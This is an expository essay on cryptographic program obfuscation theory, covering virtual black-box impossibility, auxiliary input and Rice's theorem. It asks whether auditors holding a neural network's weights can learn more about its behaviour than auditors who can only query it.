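# Program obfuscation and whether reading a neural network's weights reveals more than testing it

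## What it means to inspect a program rather than test it

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but is harder to understand. Cryptographers have developed a theory of when this is possible. The theory also applies to neural networks, because a trained network is a program made up of fixed arithmetic operations and a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Suppose two auditors examine a network for dangerous behaviour. One has the weights on her own machine, while the other can only send inputs to the network and read the outputs. The question is what she can learn from the weights that he cannot learn from testing.

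In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of a talk he gave in October 2025, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers someone who has the weights of a deep network. He asks "what can you learn from those weights in polynomial time" beyond what black-box access would already teach. Polynomial time is the theorist's stand-in for a feasible amount of computation. Without that limit, both kinds of access would reveal the same facts about the network's behaviour. An auditor with the weights can run the network herself, so she can learn anything that a colleague limited to queries can. With unlimited time, the colleague could learn everything about the network's behaviour by trying every possible input and recording the outputs. But a prompt of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms, so nobody will ever complete that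 table. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about evaluation by queries, noting that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover such a large input space.

### Two kinds of access

Black-box access is only the ability to choose inputs and see outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. White-box access means having the full description of a program or network, including every weight. Someone with this access can also watch the intermediate values (the activations) as the network runs, or change a weight and run it again.

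Writers on auditing define white-box and black-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and training pipeline as part of white-box access, and adds a grey-box level for an investigator who has logs and system prompts but no weights. Obfuscation theory has only black-box and white-box access, and its white-box access covers the finished program but not its history. This could limit what an inspector can learn. Aaronson relays a question from Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, about properties that the trained model fully determines but that may be feasible to compute only for someone who also has the training data and the random choices made in training.

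Whether more access improves audits in current practice is an empirical question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) acknowledges that access to activations could help where nobody can test all inputs, but reports that increasing access made audits only marginally better. The highest level of access it studied was to internal representations, not weights, so the result leaves Aaronson's question open.

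### Networks as circuits

The main theorems are about circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates with a set number of input bits. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of bits that come from the inputs or from earlier gates, there are no loops, and certain gates carry the output. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. (Researchers in interpretability, who study weights and activations to learn how a network produces its outputs, also speak of "circuits", but they mean a part of the network that carries out some recognisable computation.)

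Turning a network into a circuit is mechanical. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) treat every intermediate value in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, as a string of bits, and every internal operation as a function from bit strings to bit strings. Real machines store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. Multiplying two 16-bit integers by the schoolbook method takes two or three thousand gates, and adding them takes far fewer. An activation function on 16-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a lookup table can compute it if no smaller circuit is available. Replacing each arithmetic operation with the corresponding block of gates, with the weights wired in as constants, produces a circuit that matches the network bit for bit, including rounding errors. The number of gates is a constant multiple of the number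 of arithmetic operations. For a language model, the limit on prompt length fixes the number of input bits, the random choices in sampling become extra inputs, and an answer needs one copy of the circuit for each token.

There is also a closer resemblance. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least *k* of its input bits are 1. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. If that activation is the step function σ(z), equal to 1 when z ≥ 0 and to 0 otherwise, then the neuron simply is a threshold gate with weighted inputs. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the ordinary gates this way:

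$$x \wedge y = \sigma\left(x+y-\tfrac{3}{2}\right), \qquad x \vee y = \sigma\left(x+y-\tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \neg x = \sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x\right)$$

Practical networks use other activations, such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), but two ReLU neurons can compute a threshold. For a whole number s, the difference ReLU(s − k + 1) − ReLU(s − k) is 1 when s is at least k and 0 when it is smaller. ReLU networks are therefore at least as powerful as threshold circuits, as *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) states. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) describes how threshold circuits and networks with the smoother sigmoid activation can simulate each other with little overhead, as long as the weights are moderate in size.

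Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a threshold circuit whose depth stays constant however long the input can simulate a single pass of a transformer, if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This is a sharper result than the gate-by-gate translation. *Transformers in Uniform TC^0* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond anything practical.

Circuits can also be translated into networks. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) shows that replacing each gate of any circuit with a small group of neurons gives a network that is only polynomially larger. So if a circuit provably hides a secret from everyone who reads it, some neural network hides that secret too. The translation doesn't show whether ordinary training would ever produce such a network.

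### Function and form

Two programs can compute the same function with different code. For example, one can double a number by adding it to itself and another by shifting its binary digits one place to the left, and no test of their outputs will tell them apart. Neural networks can also compute the same function with different weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of 1,000 neurons allows about 10^2567 such reorderings. With ReLU neurons, one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output.

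*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the founding work of obfuscation theory, uses separate notation for a program's code and the function it computes. C is the circuit, a string that describes gates and wires, and [C] is its function. A semantic property is one that depends only on [C], such as "some input makes this network output 1" or "this model never prints a working exploit". "This network has a weight larger than 3" concerns only the code. So does "this network computes the answer through a particular intermediate step", which is the kind of claim interpretability researchers often want to establish.

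Queries can never settle a question about the code alone, since two programs that compute the same function give the same answer to every query. In that sense, inspection trivially reveals more than testing. The dispute is over semantic properties, which depend only on the function a program computes. An auditor with the weights and an auditor with only queries seek the same facts about these properties, but differ in what they can feasibly compute. Most questions about what a system will do once people use it concern semantic properties.

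### What counts as feasible

An algorithm, which may toss coins, is efficient if its running time is at most some fixed power of the input length n, up to a constant factor. *Crypto Basics 1* (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026), notes of a lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, defines a probability as negligible if, for every constant c, it falls below 1/n^c once n is large enough. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^100 is not. *Symmetric Encryption* (MIT, 2026), a set of course notes, describes negligible as "practically never". An efficient algorithm can't make a negligible chance of success non-negligible by repeating an attempt, because it can repeat the attempt only polynomially many times, and a polynomial times a negligible probability is still negligible.

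Nearly everything in cryptography depends on one-way functions. These are easy to compute, but given the output for a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Squaring a number modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes, is a standard candidate, because inverting it is as hard as factoring N. Inverting is hard only because time is limited, since exhaustive search would eventually succeed. Cryptographers widely believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem by showing that P ≠ NP.

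From one-way functions cryptographers build two further tools. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function G that stretches a short random string of n bits, the seed, into a longer string of m bits that no efficient test can tell from a random one. In symbols, for every efficient test D,

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(G(U_n))=1]-\Pr[D(U_m)=1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where U_n and U_m are uniformly random strings of n and m bits and negl(n) stands for some negligible function.

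A pseudorandom function extends the idea of a pseudorandom generator from strings to functions. It is a family of functions, one for each short secret key. For a random key, no efficient algorithm that queries the function at inputs of its choice can distinguish it from a function whose every value is random. The standard construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its seed. To evaluate the function at an n-bit input x, it starts with the key and reads x one bit at a time. At each bit, it applies the generator to the current string, then keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. The final string is the value at x. There are 2^n possible paths, but each evaluation takes only n calls to the generator.

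MIT's *Crypto Basics 2* (2026) shows that pseudorandom functions exist exactly when one-way functions do, and that no efficient learner can predict them from examples. Storing a truly random function from 128 bits to 128 bits takes a table of 2^135 bits, but a pseudorandom one takes only a short program and a 128-bit key. An auditor who can only query the pseudorandom function cannot tell that this short program exists, though anyone who holds the program and key can compute every value.

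Code does not always help this much. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys white-box learning, in which the learner receives the code that generates the labelled examples, and connects this access to the problem of inverting one-way functions.

### The virtual black box

An obfuscator O is an algorithm that takes a program P and returns another program O(P). Barak and colleagues ask three things of it. O(P) must compute the same function as P. It may be at most polynomially larger. And it must be a "virtual black box": anything that someone can efficiently compute from O(P), they could also have computed efficiently by querying P. The precise form of this last condition, virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation, is that for every efficient algorithm A (the adversary) there is an efficient algorithm S (the simulator) and a negligible function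 α such that, for every program P,

$$\Bigl|\Pr[A(O(P))=1]-\Pr[S^{P}(1^{|P|})=1]\Bigr| \le \alpha(|P|)$$

A holds the obfuscated code and outputs a single bit, such as its answer to whether P has some property. The notation S^P means that S has oracle access to P, so it can submit inputs and receive outputs. The string 1^|P|, which consists of |P| ones, gives S the size of P and allows it to run in time polynomial in that size. S may depend on A but not on P, so one simulator has to match A on every program.

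Block (2026), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, calls VBB the ideal and strongest notion of security for obfuscation. Barak and colleagues deliberately chose its weakest version, in which A outputs only one bit. If A could output a whole program, it could output O(P) itself, and no simulator could match that when P is a pseudorandom function, because queries do not suffice to write any program for it. Limiting A to one bit rules out this easy objection. VBB is easy to achieve for functions so simple that a few queries reveal them completely, because the obfuscator can query P, work out the function and print a standard program for it. But Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves VBB for all programs.

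### A stored password

Consider a circuit that takes 128 bits and outputs 1 on a single input, a password w chosen at random, and 0 on every other input. The auditor with black-box access sends guesses. Until one of them hits, every answer is 0 and tells him only that this guess was wrong, so adapting later guesses to earlier answers gains him nothing. There are 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 possible passwords, and his chance of success with q different guesses is q/2^128. For 10^18 guesses, which would take about 32 years at a billion a second, that comes to

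$$\frac{10^{18}}{3.4\times 10^{38}} \approx 3\times 10^{-21}$$

For a password of n bits the chance is q/2^n, which is negligible whenever q is polynomial in n.

The auditor with white-box access needs no guesses. In the plain version of the circuit, each input bit runs into one large AND gate, directly if the password w has a 1 in that position and through a NOT gate if it has a 0. She can read w from the positions of the NOT gates. A single threshold neuron can compute the same function. Each input has weight +1 where the password has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and the threshold is the number of 1s in w. The weighted sum reaches the threshold only when the input is w, and the signs of the 128 weights reveal the password.

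The plain code therefore fails the VBB condition badly. Let A read the code and output the first bit of w. A simulator that never guesses the password outputs 1 with the same probability whether that bit is 0 or 1, so in at least one of the two cases its probability differs from A's by at least a half.

Different code for the same function hides w better. Suppose f is a one-way function that maps 128-bit strings one-to-one onto 128-bit strings. The program can store y = f(w) in place of w and output 1 when f(x) = y. It accepts exactly the same input as before, but the auditor now has to invert f to recover w from the code. She still knows that the program accepts something, because f is onto and some input must therefore map to y. Her colleague, who only tests the program, could not tell it from one that always outputs 0, even after 10^18 answers of 0.

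## Functions whose code always reveals more than queries

Rewriting the password program with a one-way function made the password hard to recover from the code, but some functions have a secret that no rewriting can hide. Barak and colleagues constructed functions whose secret anyone can quickly extract from any program that computes them, although no efficient algorithm can find it through queries. Such a family of functions is called unobfuscatable, and its existence means that no VBB obfuscator can work for all programs.

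### Two programs that share a secret

The idea is easiest to follow with two separate programs. Pick two random strings a and b of k bits each. The first program, C, resembles the password program but outputs a whole string, and the second, D, takes the code of some program P as its input and tests it:

$$C(x)=\begin{cases} b & \text{if } x=a\\ 0^k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad D(P)=\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(a)=b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

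Here 0^k is a string of k zeros. However thoroughly an obfuscator disguises both programs, the auditor with white-box access receives O(C) and O(D) and can run O(D) with O(C) as its input. O(D) computes the same function as D, so its output depends only on whether O(C) maps a to b. It does, because O(C) computes the same function as C. She therefore gets a 1 every time, without knowing a or b.

She learns from that single bit that the first program is not Z, the program that outputs zeros on every input. If she had received O(Z) instead of O(C), the output would have been 0, except in the one case in 2^k where b is all zeros.

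Her colleague with black-box access can send strings to C and programs of his own to D. A string sent to C produces something other than zeros only if it equals a, which has probability 2^−k. A program P sent to D produces a 1 only if P(a) = b, and since b is random and he chose P without knowing it, that probability is also 2^−k. As with the password, adapting his queries to earlier answers of zero gains him nothing. After q queries, the chance that he has seen anything but zeros is at most q/2^k, and as long as he has seen only zeros he cannot tell C from Z. Any simulator S that makes q queries therefore satisfies

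$$\Bigl|\Pr[S^{C,D}=1]-\Pr[S^{Z,D}=1]\Bigr|\le \frac{q}{2^k}$$

Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation would require S to output 1 with probability close to 1 when the first program is C, and close to 0 when it is Z. No S that makes polynomially many queries can do both. For 128-bit secrets, the largest difference S can achieve between these two probabilities is as small as its chance of guessing the password, while the difference for an adversary who has the code is almost exactly 1.

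He cannot copy her method because D takes a program as input, and he can only query C. According to Barak and colleagues, the essence of all their impossibility proofs is that code is a short description of a function, which other programs can take as input.

P might run forever, so D has to stop after a fixed number of steps. A number polynomial in k is enough, because an obfuscator may slow C down only by a polynomial factor.

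### Joining the two programs

The VBB condition concerns one program, and so far the auditor has had two. Barak and colleagues combine them into a program F, which takes an extra input bit and computes C when that bit is 0 and D when it is 1. Querying F is the same as querying C and D separately. Anyone with code for F can fix the extra bit at 0 to get a program for C, fix it at 1 to get a program for D, and run the program for D on the code for C. This completes the proof for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of programs that accept inputs of any length.

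A circuit has a fixed number of input bits, so D can only take code up to a fixed length as input. When C and D are separate circuits, D can be given enough input bits to hold the largest possible O(C), because obfuscation makes C at most polynomially larger. This fails when C and D are joined into a single circuit F. The auditor then gets her code for C by fixing one input bit of O(F), so that code is about as large as all of O(F), including the part that computes D, and is too long for D's input. Widening the input makes F larger, and the code for C grows with it.

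Neural networks have the same limitation. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, while a prompt of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds about 2 megabytes, so the model is too large to fit in its own prompt.

### Feeding in the code one gate at a time

The solution is a new version of D that never receives the code of C as a whole. It contains a secret encryption key K and performs three operations, each with a short input:

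- Given a position i, it outputs an encryption of the i-th bit of a.
- Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, such as AND, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate and outputs an encryption of the result.
- Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and outputs a if they spell out b. Otherwise it outputs zeros.

The auditor with the code first collects an encryption of each bit of a. She then works through her circuit for C gate by gate, giving D the two encrypted input bits and keeping the encrypted bit that D returns. After the last gate, she has an encryption of C(a), which is b. She submits this encryption and receives a. If the first program had been Z, she would have got encrypted zeros and received nothing useful.

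Her colleague can also get the encrypted bits of a and have D compute on them. But he has no circuit for C, so he doesn't know which gates to ask for. He can't query C on a either, because C accepts only unencrypted strings and he has a only in encrypted form.

The encryption has to stay secure even though D will compute on encrypted bits for anybody. A standard scheme is enough. To encrypt a bit m, pick a random string r and output

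$$\mathrm{Enc}_K(m)=\bigl(r,\; f_K(r)\oplus m\bigr)$$

where f_K is a pseudorandom function with key K and ⊕ adds two bits modulo 2. Without K, the bit f_K(r) looks like a coin toss, so the second component hides m. (D must be deterministic, so it takes its random strings from another pseudorandom function applied to the query.)

The security proof changes D in small steps, none of which the colleague can notice. It removes the third operation, because that operation does nothing until he submits an encryption of b, and he knows nothing about b. It then makes the second operation return encryptions of 0 whatever the true result is, and makes the first return encryptions of 0 instead of encryptions of the bits of a. Nothing he receives now depends on a, so he can only guess it. Since he can't tell this D from the original, he could not have found a with the original either, except with negligible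 probability.

This argument assumes that one-way functions exist. For obfuscators that run in polynomial time, Barak and colleagues remove the assumption. Suppose an efficient VBB obfuscator existed, and apply it to a program that outputs a secret bit at one secret point and 0 everywhere else. The map from the point, the bit and the obfuscator's coin tosses to the obfuscated code would then be a one-way function. So efficient obfuscators can exist only if one-way functions do, but in that case the construction shows that every obfuscator fails.

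### Rebuilding the source

In the 2001 conference version, Barak and colleagues stated the theorem for a one-bit secret. The full version proves that the auditor can recover the entire original source code from any program that computes the same function. For this proof, the combined program gets a third part, which outputs zeros except on input a, where it outputs the complete description of D and another random string γ. The auditor splits the program she is given into its three parts and finds a as before. She runs the first part on a to get b, and the third part on a to get D and γ. With a, b, D and γ, she can write out the original source code exactly. This takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of the program she was given.

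The colleague cannot distinguish γ from a fresh random string using queries alone. Even if he chooses in advance which single bit to guess, his chance of guessing it correctly is at most negligibly above one half.

This form of the theorem covers obfuscators with unlimited computing time, because the auditor's procedure works on every program that computes the function, however the program was found. Even if an obfuscator searched all equivalent circuits of a given size for the most confusing one, the auditor would still recover the source from it.

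An unobfuscatable function cannot be learned exactly and efficiently from queries. If the colleague could use queries to write a program that computes such a function exactly, he could apply the auditor's procedure to that program and extract the secret. Conversely, any function that can be learned exactly and efficiently from queries has a perfect obfuscation. The obfuscator runs the learning algorithm and publishes the resulting program, which contains nothing that queries do not reveal. Code can therefore have an advantage over queries only when the function cannot be learned this way, and how far that holds for trained networks is a separate question. Some functions that are hard to learn can still be obfuscated. Nobody can learn the password function from queries in reasonable time, yet cryptographers have obfuscated it under various assumptions.

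### Using code without understanding it

The auditor in these proofs barely reads the code and never deciphers it. In the version with two programs, she gives O(C) to O(D) as input without looking at the code of either. In the circuit version, she looks at the gates of C only to see which operation to request next, which doesn't require knowing what the gates are for. She runs the other parts of the program as black boxes. Even when she rebuilds the source, the program itself outputs the missing pieces once she has gained entry.

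The theorem is somewhat encouraging for interpretability researchers because it proves that white-box access can reveal more than black-box access, however obfuscated the code is. But these researchers want to understand what they read, and the theorem doesn't give them a method for doing so. The auditor's advantage comes from D, a part deliberately built to compute on a secret input and to return a special output when given the right result. An image classifier has no obvious reason to contain such a part, and without one, the auditor's strategy from the proof does not apply.

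### Copies that are only approximately right

One might try to hide what the code reveals by letting the obfuscated program give some wrong outputs. This matters for neural networks because people often replace a network with an approximate copy, for example by rounding its weights to fewer bits or training a smaller network to imitate it.

Barak and colleagues consider obfuscators whose output may be wrong on any given input with some small probability ε, taken over the obfuscator's coin tosses. The procedure described so far can fail against these obfuscators because the auditor's requests to D depend on the gates in her copy of C. A malicious obfuscator can pick the circuit for C at random from exponentially many equivalent ones, work out a request that she will make for that circuit, and corrupt D on that request alone. The probability that D is wrong on any fixed input is then very small,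 but the auditor always makes the request on which D is corrupted.

She fixes this by replacing each encrypted bit with a fresh random encryption of the same bit before she sends it. Her request then depends on the circuit only through the two hidden bits and the type of gate. That leaves 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations, so each request goes wrong with probability at most 64ε. The whole procedure succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε·p(k) for some polynomial p. For this to work without weakening the encryption, D needs a pseudorandom function whose output is uniformly random whenever the user adds a random string to the request.

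The earlier work left open a weaker requirement, that the copy agree with the original on most inputs drawn from some distribution. *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2012) rules this out too for uniformly random inputs. The proof assumes trapdoor permutations, which are one-way functions that rearrange a set of strings and are easy to invert with a secret key. Under this assumption, some functions can't be obfuscated even if the copy only has to agree with the original on slightly more than half of all inputs. *Two papers on Obfuscation, Non-Black-Box Simulation, and Resettable Cryptography*, also by Bitansky and Paneth, explains that one half is the limit because below it the copy no longer determines which function it is a copy of. Assuming only one-way functions, Bitansky and Paneth also rule out copies that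 never give a wrong answer but give no answer almost all the time.

So an approximate copy of a program in these families protects the secret no better than an exact one. These families were again built for the purpose, so the result does not show that a rounded or imitated copy of an ordinary network reveals anything about the original.

### Shallow circuits

Barak and colleagues also prove that even the simple programs in TC0 include an unobfuscatable family, provided that factoring Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4) is hard. TC0 is the class of threshold circuits with polynomially many gates whose depth stays constant as the input grows. The most demanding part of the construction is evaluating pseudorandom functions, which it uses for the encryption and the random strings. Naor and Reingold had already found pseudorandom functions that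 TC0 circuits can compute. The remaining parts, such as comparing an input with a, add little depth.

Barak and colleagues do not discuss neural networks, but neurons can stand in for threshold gates, so their family of unobfuscatable circuits is also a family of neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Translating a general circuit into a network would also have produced unobfuscatable networks, but perhaps only ones that become deeper as the secrets become longer. That result would be easier to dismiss as irrelevant to practical networks, which have a fixed depth.

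For transformers the implication is weaker. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that every function a limited-precision transformer computes in a single pass is in TC0. TC0 may also contain functions that no such transformer computes, so the theorem doesn't prove that some transformer of the usual design computes an unobfuscatable function. But the shallowness of a transformer's single pass isn't a reason to dismiss the impossibility theorem, because some computations of that depth are unobfuscatable.

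### Ordinary functions and extra information

The functions so far have D built into them. Later work, beginning with Goldwasser and Kalai's *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* in 2005, put D in something else the auditor has. Goldwasser and Kalai strengthen the VBB condition so that it also holds when both the adversary and the simulator have additional information, called auxiliary input. They argue that almost any real use of obfuscation needs this. In one of their examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel, and a month later another that decrypts only her messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same secret key. Bob still has the first program when he studies the second, so a guarantee that covers each program in isolation would be of little use to Alice.

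The first program is dependent auxiliary input, because it depends on the key inside the second. If the two programs came from different people with unrelated keys, the first would be independent auxiliary input. An impossibility result for independent auxiliary input is stronger, because the adversary gets less help.

Goldwasser and Kalai prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that some classes of filter functions cannot be obfuscated with respect to independent auxiliary input. A filter function computes some underlying function at x only for a user who also supplies the solution to a puzzle that x describes. Goldwasser and Kalai compare this to a certification authority that signs a user's identity when the user presents the matching secret. The result holds when the puzzles come from an NP-complete problem (one whose solutions are easy to check and into which every other such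 problem translates) and the underlying functions are pseudorandom functions, secure encryption algorithms or randomised signature algorithms.

Goldwasser and Kalai also prove a result for dependent auxiliary input that covers far more functions but leaves two possibilities open: with such input, either no family of functions with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy can be obfuscated, or a class of much simpler functions, called point-filter functions, cannot be. A point-filter function releases one secret bit to anyone who solves a public puzzle. A family has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy if, for every polynomial p, there is a polynomially long list of inputs on which the outputs look to any efficient observer as if they contained at least p bits of true randomness. All pseudorandom functions have this property. Secure encryption algorithms and randomised signature algorithms also have it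 when they generate their random choices with a secret pseudorandom function.

Nine years later, *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) removed the alternative by assuming witness encryption, which encrypts a message so that anyone who knows a solution to a given puzzle can read it. If the puzzle has no solution, the message stays hidden from everyone. Under that assumption, no family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy has a VBB obfuscator with dependent auxiliary input.

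Their proof rests on a count. Let m be the maximum length in bits of the obfuscated program. Choose a list of inputs on which the outputs look as if they had m + k bits of randomness, meaning that no particular list of outputs has probability above 2^−(m+k). There are at most 2^m programs of m bits. If the outputs really were that random, the chance that any of these programs would reproduce them all would be at most

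$$2^m\cdot 2^{-(m+k)}=2^{-k}$$

The colleague cannot use queries to write a program of at most m bits that gives the right outputs on the list. If he could, he would be able to tell the real outputs from truly random ones, which the definition of pseudo-entropy rules out. The auditor already has such a program, the obfuscated code. The auxiliary input is a bit encrypted so that any such program can be used to decrypt it, so the auditor can read the bit but the colleague cannot. The bit can be any fact about the function that queries do not reveal.

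For independent auxiliary input, Bitansky and colleagues reach the same conclusion for all these families, not just filter functions. To prove that the stronger kind of obfuscation is impossible here, they assume that a weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. It only has to make equal-sized programs with identical behaviour indistinguishable. The auxiliary input is now an obfuscated program that takes a circuit, evaluates it on the fixed list of inputs, and applies a pseudorandom function with a hidden key to the results. This program depends only on the family, so anyone could have prepared it before the particular function was chosen.

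Bitansky and colleagues also show that auxiliary input is less optional than it may seem. The original VBB definition requires a simulator to exist for each adversary but allows it to be arbitrarily hard to find. A more useful definition would require a single universal simulator that receives the adversary's code and imitates it. They prove that this definition is equivalent to VBB with auxiliary input, so the same families fail to meet it.

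### The objection that the functions are contrived

Barak and colleagues concede that their proof relies on a "somewhat contrived counterexample". It uses a program that hides two random strings and outputs encrypted hints about them, which has no apparent use outside the proof. A critic can therefore accept the proof and still expect that most programs of interest can be obfuscated.

The authors reply that impossibility results usually come from examples of this kind, and that this one is hard to exclude because it has essentially the same computational complexity as a pseudorandom function. A class of programs too weak to contain it would also be too weak for much of cryptography. They think obfuscation might still be possible for restricted classes that contain useful programs, but the restriction would have to concern something other than computing power, such as what the functions do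 or how their code is written.

They also show that the example can be attached to useful programs. Any secure digital signature scheme can be modified using a random member C of the unobfuscatable family, with its secret string γ. The modified scheme signs a message m with the ordinary signature, the value C(m), and the signing key masked by γ. People who see only signatures learn nothing useful from the two additions, because γ looks random to them, so the scheme is as secure as the original under the standard definition. But anyone who holds a program that produces these signatures, however obfuscated, can rebuild C from it, recover γ and unmask the signing key. Similar constructions exist for encryption and pseudorandom functions, so no obfuscator can safely turn every secure private-key encryption scheme into a public-key one, which was one of the main hopes for obfuscation.

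Goldwasser and Kalai wrote their paper partly to answer the same objection, and that paper and its 2014 successor replace the contrived functions with standard ones. Some contrivance remains, because obfuscation of an ordinary pseudorandom function fails only when the auditor also has the encrypted bit or the specially prepared program, either of which someone has to make. Goldwasser and Kalai's example of Bob's two decryption programs shows that related information can arise naturally, but the proofs use auxiliary input of a very particular design.

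The objection's importance depends on how the theorem is used. A general-purpose obfuscator has to work on every program, including odd ones, so a single family of programs that can't be obfuscated is enough to rule one out. The theorem also shows that, if one-way functions exist, a program's behaviour can have a property that is easy to compute from any code that produces the behaviour but infeasible to find by queries. Barak and colleagues use this to refute one version of a conjecture that code never helps in deciding how a program behaves. The theorem is much less useful to an auditor examining a particular trained network, because these proofs give her no reason to think that the network's function resembles the unobfuscatable ones.

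## Whether code helps to decide how a program behaves

A theorem that Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis led to the conjecture that code helps people decide how a program behaves only by letting them run it.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns programs that accept inputs of any length and may run forever. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide such a property for all programs from their code. Examples include whether a program ever outputs 1 and whether it computes the same function as another given program.

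The proof shows that a method for deciding any such property would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing had shown to be undecidable. Suppose some program Q has the property and a program that never halts lacks it. (If a program that never halts has the property, the same argument works with the property negated.) To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then runs Q on its own input. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same function as Q and has the property. If M doesn't halt, neither does the new program, so it lacks the property.

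*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) offers two interpretations of the theorem. One is that all anyone can do with a program is run it. The other is that halting is the easiest non-trivial property to decide, because an algorithm for any other would also decide halting. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which applies the theorem to AI, cautions that it does not rule out deciding whether a particular program has a given property.

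Barak and colleagues show that the first interpretation is almost exactly right when time is unlimited. Suppose the auditor has the code and a procedure that decides some semantic property from it. Her colleague can't see the code but can run the program for as many steps as he likes. If he knows the code's length, he can list every program of that length and discard those whose behaviour differs from what he observes, while applying her procedure to the rest. Eventually all the remaining programs compute the same function as the real one, so her procedure returns the same result for each, and that result is his answer.

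Someone who can run a program but not read its code still needs to know the code's length. Suppose a program either always outputs 0 or outputs 1 on some number smaller than the length of the shortest program for the same function. An auditor who has the code and sees that it is 1,000 bits long only has to try the numbers below 1,000, because the shortest program can't be longer than the one she has. If her colleague can only run the program and doesn't know its length, he can keep seeing 0 and never know when he has tried enough numbers. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) proves a similar result for a class of programs that always halt, showing that a bound on the program's size, together with its behaviour, can replace the code.

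### Scaling the theorem down to circuits

A circuit always halts, and a circuit with n input bits has only 2^n possible inputs. All its outputs can be listed by running it on each input, so every semantic property of circuits is decidable in principle. Rice's theorem therefore has no direct counterpart for circuits, and the remaining question is how long the decision takes.

Replacing "undecidable" with "infeasible" in Rice's theorem gives a false statement. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan pointed to the property "outputs 0 when every input bit is 0", which is semantic and non-trivial but takes a single run to decide. They therefore considered only counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. They proved that every non-trivial counting property is at least as hard to decide as any puzzle that has at most one solution. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic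 Analogs of Rice's Theorem* (Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2000) continued this work.

Barak and colleagues instead kept all semantic properties and changed the meaning of "trivial". For them, a property is trivial if queries are enough to decide it efficiently. Their conjecture, now known as the Black-Box Hypothesis, is that every semantic property that is efficiently decidable from code is trivial in this sense. More precisely, let L be the set of circuits with some semantic property, and suppose an efficient randomised algorithm decides from the code of any circuit whether it belongs to L, with a probability of error of at most 1/3. Then there is an efficient randomised algorithm S such that, for every circuit C,

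$$C\in L \Rightarrow \Pr\bigl[S^{[C]}(1^{|C|})=1\bigr]>\tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad C\notin L \Rightarrow \Pr\bigl[S^{[C]}(1^{|C|})=0\bigr]>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

As in the definition of VBB obfuscation, S can query C and receives C's size, which it may use as information about C. In Impagliazzo and colleagues' version, S receives an upper bound on the size, so it can "see how large the box is" without looking inside.

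The algorithm that reads code has to work on every circuit, however it is written. An algorithm can find the password in the plain password circuit from the positions of its NOT gates, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the same method fails on a circuit that stores the password in scrambled form.

Impagliazzo and colleagues also observe that code can give an advantage only when a function's circuit is much smaller than its full table of outputs. If the circuit's size is close to 2^n, an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in that size can query every input. Language models are far below that limit because they have vastly more possible prompts than weights.

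### Why a proof would separate P from NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. Circuit satisfiability asks whether a circuit with one output bit outputs 1 for at least one input. It belongs to NP because that input is the proof, and it is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would show that P = NP.

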